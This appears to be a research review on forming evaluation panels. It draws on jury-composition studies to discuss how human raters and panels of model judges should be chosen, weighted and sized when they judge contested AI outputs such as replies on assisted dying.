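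The result for Arabic names rests on few cases. Of the 1,152 defendants, 255 had such names, and a Sweden Democrat sat on 9 per cent of cases, so about 23 of these defendants would have faced one. The result for female victims rests on more. A Left Party member sat on 20 per cent of cases and half of all cases had a female victim, so about 115 defendants would have been in cases with both.

A lay judge can change a verdict by voting or by persuading the others. In a 2015 draft of the study, Anwar and colleagues simulated the verdicts as if lay judges had not influenced one another, and concluded that most of the effect came from the party members' own votes. Left Party members sometimes persuaded colleagues whose votes decided the case, but Sweden Democrats rarely did.

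A later draft estimated limits on the size of this influence instead. Anwar and colleagues found that much of it could be "dissent aversion", in which a lay judge whose vote won't change the result joins the majority to make the verdict unanimous. In at least one kind of case, a Left Party member's presence seemed to make colleagues who held the opposite view more firm in it. Only 8 per cent of verdicts or sentences had a recorded dissent. Votes split much more often in the 2015 simulation, so the public record probably understates how often the four judges disagreed.

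This is the court research that comes closest to a panel whose members disagree about values. The lay judges were deciding whether someone had committed a crime, which their politics should not have affected. Values can play a much larger part in deciding whether a reply on assisted dying is fair, so raters' viewpoints could well have a larger effect.

### Different votes and more careful judging

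Adding members of a new group to a panel can change its result because they vote differently, but their presence may also change how the other members judge. Sommers designed an experiment that can separate these two effects.

He formed 29 mock juries of six in Michigan, mostly from people who had reported for jury duty. Fourteen juries were all white, and fifteen had four white and two Black members. Each jury watched a 30-minute video of the trial of a Black man charged with sexual assault. Jurors could see who else was on their jury, but they recorded private verdicts before deliberating.

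| Jurors | Voted guilty before discussion |
|---|---|
| White, on an all-white jury | 50.5% |
| White, on a mixed jury | 33.8% |
| Black, on a mixed jury | 23.3% |

On the mixed juries, 30.7 per cent of participants voted guilty, about 20 points fewer than on the all-white juries. If the white members had voted as white people did on all-white juries, the figure would have been about 42 per cent. So the Black members' votes account for about 8 of the 20 points, and the difference in how white members voted accounts for the other 12. This split is rough because only 30 participants were Black.

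Mixed juries also mentioned more of the 46 main facts in their discussions, averaging 30.5 compared with 25.9 for all-white juries, and made 4.1 factual errors instead of 7.3. White members of mixed juries each raised 5.3 new facts on average, compared with 4.3 for white members of all-white juries, and made fewer errors, so Black members did not supply most of the extra facts. White members of mixed juries were also more willing to talk about racism. When someone mentioned racism, another member objected that it was irrelevant on all five of the all-white juries where it came up, but on only two of the nine mixed juries.

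Getting more facts right is an improvement, but voting guilty less often may not be, because nobody knew the right verdict in this trial. In the same experiment, Sommers gave half the juries a questionnaire about racism in the legal system before the video and gave the other half a neutral one. Before discussion, 34 per cent of people who had answered the questions about racism voted guilty, compared with 47 per cent of the rest. But the questions had no reliable effect on how many facts the juries discussed or how many errors they made, whereas sitting on a mixed jury was associated with more careful discussion as well as fewer guilty votes.

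Sommers suspects that serving on racially mixed juries made white members more concerned about avoiding prejudice, though he did not measure this concern. Only one of the 29 juries convicted, so his results can't show whether a jury's make-up changes its final verdict.

The more careful judging depends on people knowing who else is on the panel. Raters who never learn about one another will still add different votes, but probably not the extra care. An evaluator might recover some of that care by telling raters that people with other views will read their reasons. This would not expose anyone to pressure in a discussion, but it needs testing, because white jurors may worry about seeming racist in front of Black jurors, while a supporter of assisted dying may feel no such worry about an opponent. The Left Party member whose colleagues held more firmly to their own views suggests that political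 differences can have the opposite effect.

### When demographics predict votes and when attitudes do

English research gives less reason to expect that a jury's racial make-up will change its verdict. Cheryl Thomas of University College London showed real jurors at English courts versions of a filmed trial that differed in the defendant's race. In *Are Juries Fair?* (2010), she reported that all-white juries did not discriminate against defendants from ethnic minorities. In an earlier study of racially mixed juries, race had affected some individual jurors' votes but not the juries' verdicts.

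Thomas also analysed more than 68,000 jury verdicts from England and Wales and found similar conviction rates for white, Asian and Black defendants. As with other simple comparisons, though, the evidence could have been stronger against some groups than others. The filmed trial doesn't have this weakness, so it is stronger evidence against a general effect of race. But it doesn't refute the Florida findings. English juries have twelve members instead of six, English lawyers can't remove jurors without giving a reason, and the countries have different histories. Any of these differences might matter.

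The wider literature suggests that jurors' demographics matter mainly in relation to the case. Devine and colleagues' list of factors with consistent effects on jury decisions includes jurors' attitudes and the demographic similarity between jury and defendant, but not the jury's race, sex or age alone. Sommers likewise describes inconsistent results from the few mock-juror studies that compared Black and white participants.

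*Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning* (Murthy, Krishnamaneni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much knowing people's demographics improves predictions of their verdicts beyond knowing their attitudes. The researchers recruited 410 people online to judge an employee's wrongful dismissal claim. Before reading the case, participants answered questions about themselves and about workplace fairness, discrimination and responsibility. The researchers trained a statistical model on two thirds of the people who had taken a side, then used it to predict the verdicts of the other 137.

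The model predicted verdicts correctly 81.8 per cent of the time from answers about attitudes, and adding race and gender did not change its accuracy. The majority vote of three professional jury consultants who saw the same questionnaires was correct 69.3 per cent of the time. Always guessing the more common verdict would have been correct about 57 per cent of the time.

Race and gender could still have been related to the verdicts. The comparison shows that they added nothing once the model included people's attitudes, which could have differed between groups. It also covers only one case, and the participants did not deliberate. But Anwar and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Swedish surveys. Party differences in attitudes to crime and punishment barely changed when the researchers adjusted for age, gender, education and other characteristics, and party predicted the attitudes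 better than those characteristics did.

An evaluator who wants both sides of the assisted-dying debate on a panel should ask people whether they support legalisation, instead of guessing from their age or sex. The question has to be about assisted dying itself, because a panel balanced between left and right could still consist almost entirely of people who favour legalisation.

But attitude questions also miss relevant differences in experience. Two people may both oppose assisted dying, a man for religious reasons and a woman because a doctor once assumed that her disability made her life not worth living. She may notice a condescending phrase in the reply that he misses. Because they both oppose legalisation, an evaluator who asked only about that would not know to include her.

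### Jury size and who gets a seat

A small panel may not have the mix of members an evaluator wants. If jurors are drawn at random, we would expect small juries to often leave out a minority altogether, and court records show that they do.

In *Achieving Diversity on the Jury* (2009), Diamond and other colleagues examined how 277 civil juries were formed. Lawyers' peremptory challenges were related to jurors' race and ethnicity, but the two sides' challenges had offsetting effects on the juries' make-up. Jury size had a substantial effect. *Time to Reflect* (Boyce, 2021) reports that 28.1 per cent of the six-member juries had no Black juror, compared with 2.1 per cent of the twelve-member juries.

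Jury size probably does not explain the whole difference. If 28.1 per cent of random six-member juries have no Black member, then about 19 per cent of the jury pool is Black. Twelve-member juries drawn from the same pool would have no Black member about 8 per cent of the time, nearly four times as often as the study found. The larger juries may have sat in different courts or heard different kinds of cases. Boyce also describes a study of 133 municipal trials in California, which found that juries of eight were more than twice as likely as juries of twelve to have at most one Black juror.

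Even when challenges cancel out on average, a single challenge can remove the only minority member of a jury pool. Bayer, one of the economists behind the Florida study, has suggested letting lawyers choose between whole juries instead of striking individuals, according to the Duke Chronicle (2019). He expects this to make juries more likely to include someone from a small minority. If a chatbot's developer and its critics both want a say in who judges it, an evaluator could adapt the idea by drawing several panels at random and letting each side reject one whole panel, but not individual raters.

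### Choosing the members of an evaluator jury

A simple random draw suits an evaluator who wants to know what a population thinks and can use a large panel or many small ones. Nobody has to decide in advance which differences matter, and the evaluator can't choose people who will give a convenient answer. But the draw has to reach the whole population. Harris County's juries show how much the people who serve can differ from the local population, and people who answer an online advertisement for raters may differ even more.

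Demographic quotas make the most sense when the reply is about a particular group or will affect it more than others. The Florida and Texas studies suggest this, since jurors' backgrounds affected how juries treated Black defendants. Reserved seats would suit a reply about pressure on disabled people, but not one about the merits of a sales tax, unless the evaluator has evidence that groups see the issue differently.

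Reserved seats distort the overall result unless the evaluator corrects for them. Suppose disabled people make up 10 per cent of the population but have three of the panel's twelve seats, or 25 per cent. To estimate what the population thinks, each of their votes should count as 0.4 of a vote (10 divided by 25), and each of the other nine as 1.2 (90 divided by 75). The evaluator should also report the two groups' votes separately, because the reserved members' views have little effect on the weighted total.

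Viewpoint quotas are better when the disagreement is about values and the evaluator knows roughly where people divide. The Swedish results and the wrongful dismissal experiment both support choosing people by their views on the disputed issue. The evaluator should ask people for those views before showing them the reply, since reading it could change their views.

Setting the mix of viewpoints on a panel can also determine its verdict. If six supporters and six opponents of assisted dying each judge the reply by whether it favours their side, the panel will split evenly whatever the reply contains. The overall count is then uninformative, and so is comparing it with public opinion if 70 per cent of the public support legalisation. Evaluators learn more by asking whether most people in each camp find the reply fair. Jury learning predicts the votes of a panel whose mix the evaluator specifies,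 so the evaluator must also decide whose views should count.

Any of these methods may put only one member of some group on a panel. Suppose a panel of twelve includes one disabled person. She may raise an objection nobody else has thought of, and her vote can decide a close result. Her presence may also make the others more careful, although Sommers seated two Black jurors on each mixed jury so that neither would lack an ally. A private vote would protect her from pressure to agree, but she would still have only one vote in twelve.

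One disabled rater can't speak for disabled people as a group, since they disagree about assisted dying just as other people do. If she finds the reply fair, the evaluator has learned one person's opinion and should not report that disabled people approve of it. To estimate the share of disabled people who approve to within about 10 percentage points, an evaluator would need around 100 disabled raters chosen at random.

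## Studies of human raters judging contested AI outputs

AI evaluations usually use three to five raters per item, according to Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) in *DICES Dataset*, and evaluators often keep only the majority's answer.

Suppose ten people judge whether the reply on assisted dying is acceptable. One sentence in it mentions severe disability as an understandable reason for wanting to die. Seven raters accept the reply. The other three, who are the only disabled people on the panel, object because they think the sentence treats their lives as not worth living. The majority label is "acceptable", just as it would be if all ten had accepted the reply.

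If this split occurs on a hundred replies, the evaluator pays for 300 objections and the majority labels discard them all. A model judge that matched every majority label would score 100 per cent while contradicting the disabled raters on every reply.

Adding raters doesn't solve the problem. If disabled people made up 30 per cent of a large pool and they alone objected, a random panel of three would label the reply unacceptable 22 per cent of the time, a panel of five 16 per cent, and a very large panel almost never. Larger panels would produce more consistent labels only because they would outvote the objectors more often.

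*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier measurement of how much majority labels can overstate a classifier's performance. A classifier of toxic comments scored 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its score fell to 0.73 when researchers properly counted the judgements of people outside the majority.

### Jury learning

Gordon and colleagues developed jury learning so that whoever runs a classifier must decide openly whose judgements it should follow. They used a dataset in which 17,280 people had rated 107,620 social media comments for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 4, with five people rating each comment. When scores of 1 or more were counted as "toxic", the raters disagreed with each other 35.9 per cent of the time.

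The method has four steps:

1. A model learns to predict how each individual rater would score a comment that nobody has rated yet. It uses the text of the comment, the rater's own past scores and the groups the rater belongs to, much as a film service predicts what a subscriber will like.
2. The person running the system fills twelve seats by description, such as "Black woman" or "conservative".
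3. The system picks raters at random who fit those descriptions, predicts their scores and averages them.
4. It repeats the draw, 100 times in the researchers' test, and takes the median of the averages as the verdict.

Repeating the draw shows how much the verdict depends on who is selected. If 85 of 100 juries find a comment toxic, the other 15 reach the opposite verdict with members who fit the same descriptions. The system can also search for the smallest change in the jury's make-up that would reverse the verdict.

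On new comments, the system's predictions of individual scores were off by an average of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier, which predicts one score per comment for everybody. When Gordon and colleagues let their model use raters' groups but not their individual identities, the error was 0.81. Group membership therefore accounted for less than a third of the improvement, although the dataset recorded race, gender, age, education, politics, religion and whether people had children. Most of the rest came from differences between people within the same groups. Some of those differences may concern values, but others may only reflect strictness, since two people with the same opinion of a comment can give it different scores.

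To see what juries people would choose, the researchers recruited 18 moderators of online communities, mostly on Discord and Reddit. Each moderator filled twelve jury seats for an imaginary platform by race, gender and political affiliation. The researchers analysed only 16 of the juries because two moderators had used the category "Other" to mean "anyone".

The moderators gave about three quarters of their jury seats to non-white members, 2.9 times the non-white share of the dataset's raters, who were 74 per cent white. The share of non-binary members was 31.5 times that in the dataset. Ten of the sixteen moderators said they had given priority to groups that the sample comments attacked.

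These juries reversed an average of 13.6 per cent of the standard classifier's decisions. The reversals tended to involve divisive comments. Pairs of raters disagreed 46.4 per cent of the time about the reclassified comments and 37.2 per cent of the time about the others.

However, some of the decisions behind the 14 per cent might have changed whatever jury the moderators chose, because the two systems also differ in how they predict scores. Jury learning was more accurate even when its raters were drawn from the dataset in their usual proportions. Running jury learning twice, once with the moderators' juries and once with the dataset's own mix, would better isolate the effect of choosing a jury.

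### Predicted jurors and the people who choose them

The system predicted how jurors would vote on comments they had never seen. It did this by extending patterns in each juror's past ratings, which for most people in this dataset covered about 20 comments, so it could not account for a juror noticing something new or changing her mind.

Averaging removes some of the error. For 550 actual groups of ten raters, the predicted average was off by 0.27 points, less than half the error for individual raters. But averaging can't correct a mistake that the model makes about every member of a group. Gordon and colleagues warn that misrepresenting minority views could do substantial harm. They recommend reporting errors separately for each group and involving people in checking the predictions.

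The system also gives a lot of power to whoever chooses the jurors. They could give disabled people three seats or none, and Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier. A company could also blame an unpopular decision on the jury it had chosen. Gordon and colleagues propose that companies publish the make-up of their juries and let affected people challenge it, as parties in American courts can challenge the removal of a juror on improper grounds. This would expose bad choices but leave companies in charge of choosing the juries.

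*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) shows mathematically that with a fixed number of raters, some error remains however many examples each one labels, and only adding raters can reduce it. Many people who each rate a few replies are therefore more useful for predicting new raters' views than a few people who rate thousands.

### How safety ratings differ between people

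Aroyo and colleagues built DICES, a dataset of safety ratings, to study disagreement between people from different backgrounds. Its more detailed part contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. All 123 raters, based in the United States, judged every conversation by answering 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters in twelve groups, one for each combination of three age bands and four racial or ethnic categories.

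Nineteen raters were removed for poor work. Of the overall judgements made by the remaining 104, just over 60 per cent were "safe", 33 per cent "unsafe" and 6 per cent "unsure".

The majority label differed from a safety expert's label on 34 per cent of the conversations. On 30 per cent, the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe"; the reverse happened on only 4 per cent. Majority voting may explain part of this imbalance, because a conversation that 45 per cent of raters consider unsafe is still labelled safe. The experts worked for the company and wrote its guidelines for raters, so they may also have applied a stricter standard than the public would, and their labels are not a definitive measure of safety.

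Aroyo and colleagues found that some demographic characteristics affected perceptions of safety more than others. Latine raters agreed with one another the most on a standard measure of reliability, but on two measures of how concentrated the answers were, white raters agreed most and multiracial raters least. Both results can be right because a group that nearly always answers "safe" has concentrated answers even if its members flag completely different conversations.

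Group results for a single conversation are imprecise, even in this unusually large panel. If 7 of the 23 Black raters call a conversation unsafe, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points in either direction. Averages over all 350 conversations are steadier, but they still come from the same 23 people.

Removing careless raters also changed the panel's make-up. The published totals imply that the researchers dropped 14 of 61 men but only 5 of 62 women, a difference that chance would rarely produce. They looked for people who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. Those are reasonable signs of carelessness, but someone who sincerely thinks chatbots should be free to discuss anything might also mark every conversation "safe". An evaluator should recheck any quotas after removing raters and report the results with and without those raters.

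### How people perceive political slant

Andrew Hall and his coauthors asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge the political slant of AI answers. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and collected 180,126 judgements. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that, on 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning.

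Republicans and Democrats disagreed more about how much the models slanted than about the direction. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in all eight companies' models and Democrats saw one in seven, but Harrison reports that Republicans thought the slant was more drastic. Hall's essay *AI's Political Architecture* describes a later round that covered models released by late summer 2025. Republicans again saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did in each of the five models compared, but Democrats still saw some in three.

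Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave higher quality ratings to answers that people had scored as unslanted than to answers slanted towards either party. So people can agree that they want unslanted answers and still disagree about which answers are unslanted. The party averages don't show how much people within a party disagreed. If Democrats saw a mild slant on average, it could be that most of them saw a little, or that a third saw a lot and the rest saw none.

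Some of the difference between parties may come from what people believe about the chatbot before they read its answer. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which people talked to ChatGPT and then rated its political bias. Without any intervention, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think it was biased against their party. Two treatments meant to make people see ChatGPT as biased against their own party raised that perception among both Republicans and Democrats, and the difference between the parties was no longer statistically significant. Participants rated the chatbot as a whole rather than a single reply, but people running an evaluation can easily guard against the same influence by hiding which company's model wrote each reply.

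Hall argues that companies should not use their own models to grade political bias, partly because models' ratings often differ from those of ordinary Americans. Large surveys are expensive, but he suggested to Harrison that companies could regularly survey small groups and train AI on their answers, an approach that resembles jury learning. He said AI could not yet accurately predict users' perceptions.

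### What laboratories learn from the public

Researchers have also asked the public how AI should behave in general. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a project that gathered public preferences through Polis, a platform where people vote on one another's short statements. The researchers turned those preferences into written principles and trained a language model to follow them. But people who all support a principle such as "be balanced" may still disagree about whether the reply on assisted dying meets it.

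In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model instructed to apply the company's published rules for its chatbots. On average, people agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

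That average could hide a large divide. It would be 80 per cent whether every participant agreed with the model four times in five, or four fifths of them always agreed with it and the rest never did. OpenAI left disagreement between participants to future research, but published the data so that others can study it.

Mitchell Gordon, who led the work on jury learning, was a core contributor to this project. The project partly addresses the objection about predicted jurors, because people ranked the replies themselves. But OpenAI didn't ask these people whether they supported the final changes to its rules. The company also chose the prompts and decided which proposals to adopt, so it kept most of the power that critics of jury learning worry about.

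### More raters or more replies

An evaluator with a fixed budget can ask many people about a few replies or a few people about many replies. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, compare this choice to reviewing a restaurant. A thousand people could each try one meal, which gives a good idea of overall quality, or twenty people could all try the same fifty meals, which gives more information about each dish.

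Estimating how many people would object to one reply takes many raters. If 30 per cent of a population would object, a random panel of five has a margin of error of about 40 percentage points, and a panel of 40 still has a margin of about 14.

Evaluators usually want to compare models, though, and the best choice then depends on how they score the models. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied this with simulations based on five datasets of human ratings, including DICES. They simulated answers from a pool of people and from two models labeling the same items. Model A answers the way the people do, and Model B does the same but with random noise added. They then looked for the smallest number of ratings that reliably showed that A was better.

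In the DICES simulation with 30 per cent noise, 1,000 ratings, one on each of 1,000 items, were enough to compare the models by how often they matched the majority label. Comparing them by how closely they matched the full distribution of answers took only 500 ratings, with 80 raters on each of about six items.

Majority voting works better with few raters because the majority of many answers hides noise. In the simulation, each model gives as many answers per item as there are raters. With 80 answers, the noise in model B's answers rarely changes their majority, so B looks nearly as good as A. A score based on the full distribution of answers still shows the difference.

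These simulations treated every rating as if it came from a different person. But a rater who is strict about one conversation will probably be strict about the next. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, accounted for this by sampling actual raters and keeping each person's ratings together. The table shows the smallest number of DICES ratings, among those they tried, that separated the two models.

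| How the models are scored | Noise in model B | Ignoring who gave each rating | Keeping each rater's ratings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with majority label | 30% | 5,000 (40 per item) | 5,000 (40 per item) |
| Match with majority label | 20% | 25,000 (20 per item) | More than 50,000 |
| Match with full distribution | 30% | 1,000 (40 per item) | 1,000 (100 per item) |
| Match with full distribution | 20% | 1,000 (80 per item) | 2,500 (100 per item) |

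Comparing the models by the full distribution took far fewer ratings in every case. Ignoring who gave each rating made the evidence look stronger than it was, much as ignoring error correlation exaggerates the effective number of votes. This effect was most obvious when the models were similar. With 20 per cent noise, even 50,000 ratings were not enough to tell them apart by majority label once the researchers kept each rater's ratings together.

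The third column also lists five times as many ratings as the 2025 simulation needed for the majority label with 30 per cent noise, although neither accounts for who gave each rating. The gap comes from the change in simulation method, so all these numbers are rough guides.

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item could give more repeatable results than fewer ratings on more items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, because it found that rating more documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. But it tested a much narrower range, comparing only one rating with two, and two ratings are too few to show much about how opinion is distributed.

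Korn and Welty advise using more than ten raters per item to capture the range of opinion. For contested outputs, the simulations often suggest 40 or more. The simulations apply most directly to choosing between two model judges by how well each reproduces human judgements. Comparing two chatbots is a different task, and a chatbot that consistently offends one group is doing more than adding random noise. Ten replies also can't cover every subject on which a chatbot might be unfair, however many people rate them. An evaluator could ask a few people about a wide range of replies to find the divisive ones, then ask 100 people about a random sample of those.

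### What raters can settle by discussion

Gordon and colleagues mention earlier projects that tried to reduce disagreement by writing clearer tasks or by having annotators discuss and resolve their differences. They accept that these methods can settle some disagreements, but they think much of the disagreement about matters such as harassment will remain because people dispute what should count as harassment.

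One of the DICES questions shows a problem that discussion could solve. It asks about "political affiliations", which Aroyo and colleagues explain as engaging in or downplaying any controversial topic. A rater who applied this literally would have to flag every reply about assisted dying, while another might flag only replies that take a side. The two would constantly disagree even if they had the same politics, and they would find out why in a short conversation.

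Such a misunderstanding can have a large effect, because a "yes" to any of the 16 questions marked the whole conversation as "unsafe". A rater with a 2 per cent chance of a mistaken "yes" on each question, independently of the others, would wrongly flag 28 per cent of safe conversations.

Discussion can also correct a misreading, but nobody on the panel of ten has misread the sentence about disability. Only the three disabled raters think it is demeaning. Discussion might still change some votes, since the other seven may never have considered how the sentence sounds to a disabled person. But the three would also face the pressure that led some jurors in the hung-jury study to accept verdicts they disagreed with.

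An evaluator can get most of the benefit of discussion by holding it before raters judge the real replies. Raters could try the instructions on a few practice replies and discuss where they differed. The evaluator would then rewrite any unclear instructions and have everyone judge the real replies separately. If disagreement persists, the evaluator can ask each rater to state the rule she applied and quote the passage she applied it to. Raters who state the same rule and quote the same passage but vote differently probably disagree about values, and more discussion is unlikely to settle it.

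### Reporting the spread and making a decision

When disagreement remains, the evaluator can report the full distribution of votes. This keeps information that would be lost in a majority label, and readers can still calculate that label themselves.

Gordon and colleagues argue that knowing the distribution of opinion isn't enough to make a decision. Someone who learns that 60 per cent of people consider a comment toxic, 30 per cent don't and 10 per cent are unsure still has to decide whether to remove it. They think the decision should often depend on who objects and why, which the percentages don't show. They also cite an experiment in which people who saw arguments for the competing labels chose to review more of the contentious cases themselves. An evaluator should therefore publish the totals, the results by group and some of the raters' reasons.

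A company deciding which version of a chatbot to release needs a threshold too. Suppose disabled people make up 10 per cent of the population, and raters judge two versions on questions about assisted dying:

| | Disabled people who find the replies acceptable | Others who find them acceptable | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Version B | 30% | 90% | 84% |

If the company releases the version with more support overall, it will choose B. If it also requires at least half of disabled people to find the replies acceptable, it will choose A. The distribution doesn't show which rule is right, but a critic can use it to see what the company gave up by following its rule and whom the rule affected.

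A minimum approval rate for each group works badly when the groups are small. The DICES design called for about ten raters in each of twelve groups. Suppose 60 per cent of the people in every group would accept a chatbot's replies, and the company requires at least half of the raters in each group to accept them. Any one group of ten would fall short by chance about 17 per cent of the time. At least one of the twelve would fall short 89 per cent of the time, and the company would then reject a chatbot that most people in every group accept.

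With 100 raters in a group, the chance that the group falls short drops to about 2 per cent. A company that can't afford 1,200 raters could name in advance the one or two groups that the replies affect most, recruit 100 people from each, and apply the minimum only to those groups.

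## Experiments with model judges that vote separately

Language models cost far less than human raters, so a company that can't afford 1,200 people may use a panel of model judges instead. In nearly all the experiments described here, each model grades an output without seeing the other models' votes, so no judge can just follow the majority.

In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) at the AI company Cohere proposed panels of model judges that vote separately, when evaluators usually relied on one large model, most often GPT-4. Their panel had three smaller models, each from a different developer: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. In three question-answering tests, the model judges and human annotators each saw a question, a reference answer and a chatbot's answer, and decided whether the chatbot was right.

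The table shows how closely the judges agreed with the annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

| Test | GPT-4 | Average of the three small judges | Best of the three | Panel of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.736 | 0.749 | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.885 | 0.902 | 0.906 |
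| HotpotQA | 0.830 | 0.840 | 0.873 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 every time and cost seven to eight times less. But on Natural Questions, each small judge on its own also beat GPT-4. The panel was only slightly better than its best member on two tests and slightly worse on the third.

GPT-4 was also an unusually weak baseline. Verga and colleagues suspected that it relied on background knowledge when it only had to compare two answers. Telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725. The experiment is good evidence that three cheap judges could replace one expensive judge on these tasks, but it only weakly supports the claim that three judges are much better than one.

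### Nine judges and two effective votes

Kohli tested a larger panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, MNLI, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer was the reference label.

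The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The formula for the effective number of votes then gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Kohli repeated the experiment on SNLI, a similar test; on AlphaNLI, in which judges pick the likelier of two explanations; and on RewardBench, in which they pick the better of two chatbot replies.

| Test | Error correlation | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted panel accuracy if errors were independent |
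|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by 0.2 percentage points, a difference that chance could easily produce. Adding judges would hardly help, since five already provide as much information as 1.95 independent votes. Halving the correlation between judges would raise the figure for all nine to about 3.5.

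All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI pairs and were correct on 290 of them, or 90.9 per cent. An evaluator who treated the unanimous verdicts as settled would therefore have accepted 29 mistakes. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never agree unanimously on a wrong answer. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones, in which the majority was right only 63.1 per cent of the time.

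Some of these may not be real mistakes. Every judge missed the reference label on 51 pairs, but for those pairs an average of 35 per cent of the human annotators had given the same answer as the panel. Most of the 51 came from the third of pairs on which people disagreed most.

Kohli estimates that simulated ten-member human panels would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the same items, about twice as many as the models. For nine members, the formula gives roughly 3.9 to 5.5. The comparison favours people because the annotators' own answers set the reference labels, so a large enough sample of annotators would be right by definition, while the models could all be wrong together.

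### Where shared errors come from

The simplest way to form a panel is to ask one model several times. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested this on 419 pairs of replies from a benchmark designed to mislead judges. A single vote from a small Qwen model was right 46.3 per cent of the time, a majority of three votes 47.5 per cent and a majority of five 48.2 per cent.

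Error correlations within the repeated Qwen panels ranged from 0.94 to 0.97, so five votes were equivalent to about 1.04 independent votes. The small rise in accuracy could easily be due to chance. For five independent judges this inaccurate, Condorcet's formula predicts that accuracy would fall to 43 per cent. Errors were less correlated across repeated votes from models in the MiniMax family, at 0.66 to 0.71, but five votes were still equivalent to only about 1.3 independent ones.

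In Kohli's panel, judges from different developers were only slightly less correlated than judges from the same one. The two pairs from the same family had correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for pairs from different families. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different developers. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2 per cent.

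Hossain and colleagues found that weaker models' errors were less correlated. They created ten judges by giving two kinds of prompt to each of five small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. On 1,133 pairs of chatbot replies, the judges' average error correlation was 0.206, so the panel was worth 3.51 independent votes. Three much stronger models from different developers, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, had an error correlation of 0.56 and were worth 1.41 independent votes.

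Yet on 400 pairs that both panels judged, the stronger panel's majority was right 93.3 per cent of the time, compared with 60.3 per cent for the ten small judges, counting ties as errors. The effective number of votes is therefore a poor basis for choosing between panels of very different ability.

The three strong judges' average accuracy fell from 92 to 71 per cent on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of human preferences about safety. Their majority vote was right only 68 per cent of the time. Adding the five small models and three Gemini models raised the majority's accuracy to 71.3 per cent.

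Ignoring shared errors can also exaggerate the difference between two chatbots. Hossain and colleagues compared better and worse replies in repeated samples of 100 pairs. On one category of question, the difference was statistically significant in 79 per cent of samples when every judge's vote counted as a separate observation, but in only 52 per cent when each pair of replies counted once.

Different kinds of models may still make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested two "decision models", which give a probability for each permitted answer without writing an explanation. When one, Jev, was wrong and most confident, ordinary language models gave the same wrong answer 96 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time expected if the errors were independent.

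On all seven tests that used graded scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. This may be partly because the judges all score more strictly than people do. An evaluator could check by comparing the judges' average scores with the human averages before concluding that the models misunderstand the task.

### The average judge and the best judge

A panel can be more accurate than its average member but less accurate than its best one. Suppose one judge is right 90 per cent of the time and two others 70 per cent, with independent errors. Their majority is right 87 per cent of the time, above the judges' average of 77 per cent but below the best judge's 90, because the two weaker judges sometimes make the same mistake and outvote the stronger one.

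Kohli's results on MNLI fit this pattern. The nine judges were right 67.5 per cent of the time on average, so the panel's 72.0 per cent was a clear improvement on picking one at random, but not on using the best judge. Kohli describes the 2024 proposal as a comparison with the average judge, but the proposal's main comparison was with GPT-4, which wasn't on the panel.

Someone who has no idea which model is the best judge should compare the panel with the average judge, because that is the performance they can expect from picking one at random, while someone who already knows the best model should compare the panel with that model.

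Few evaluators know in advance which model will judge best, and the best model changes with the task. Qwen3-32B was the best judge on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. An evaluator who had picked Claude for its SNLI score would have got 68.3 per cent on MNLI, less than the panel. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, a different model led on each of three sets of paired replies. Qian, Sun and colleagues, in *Who can we trust?*, also found that judges' performance varied substantially between tasks, and noted that evaluators may have no human labels to calibrate the judges against.

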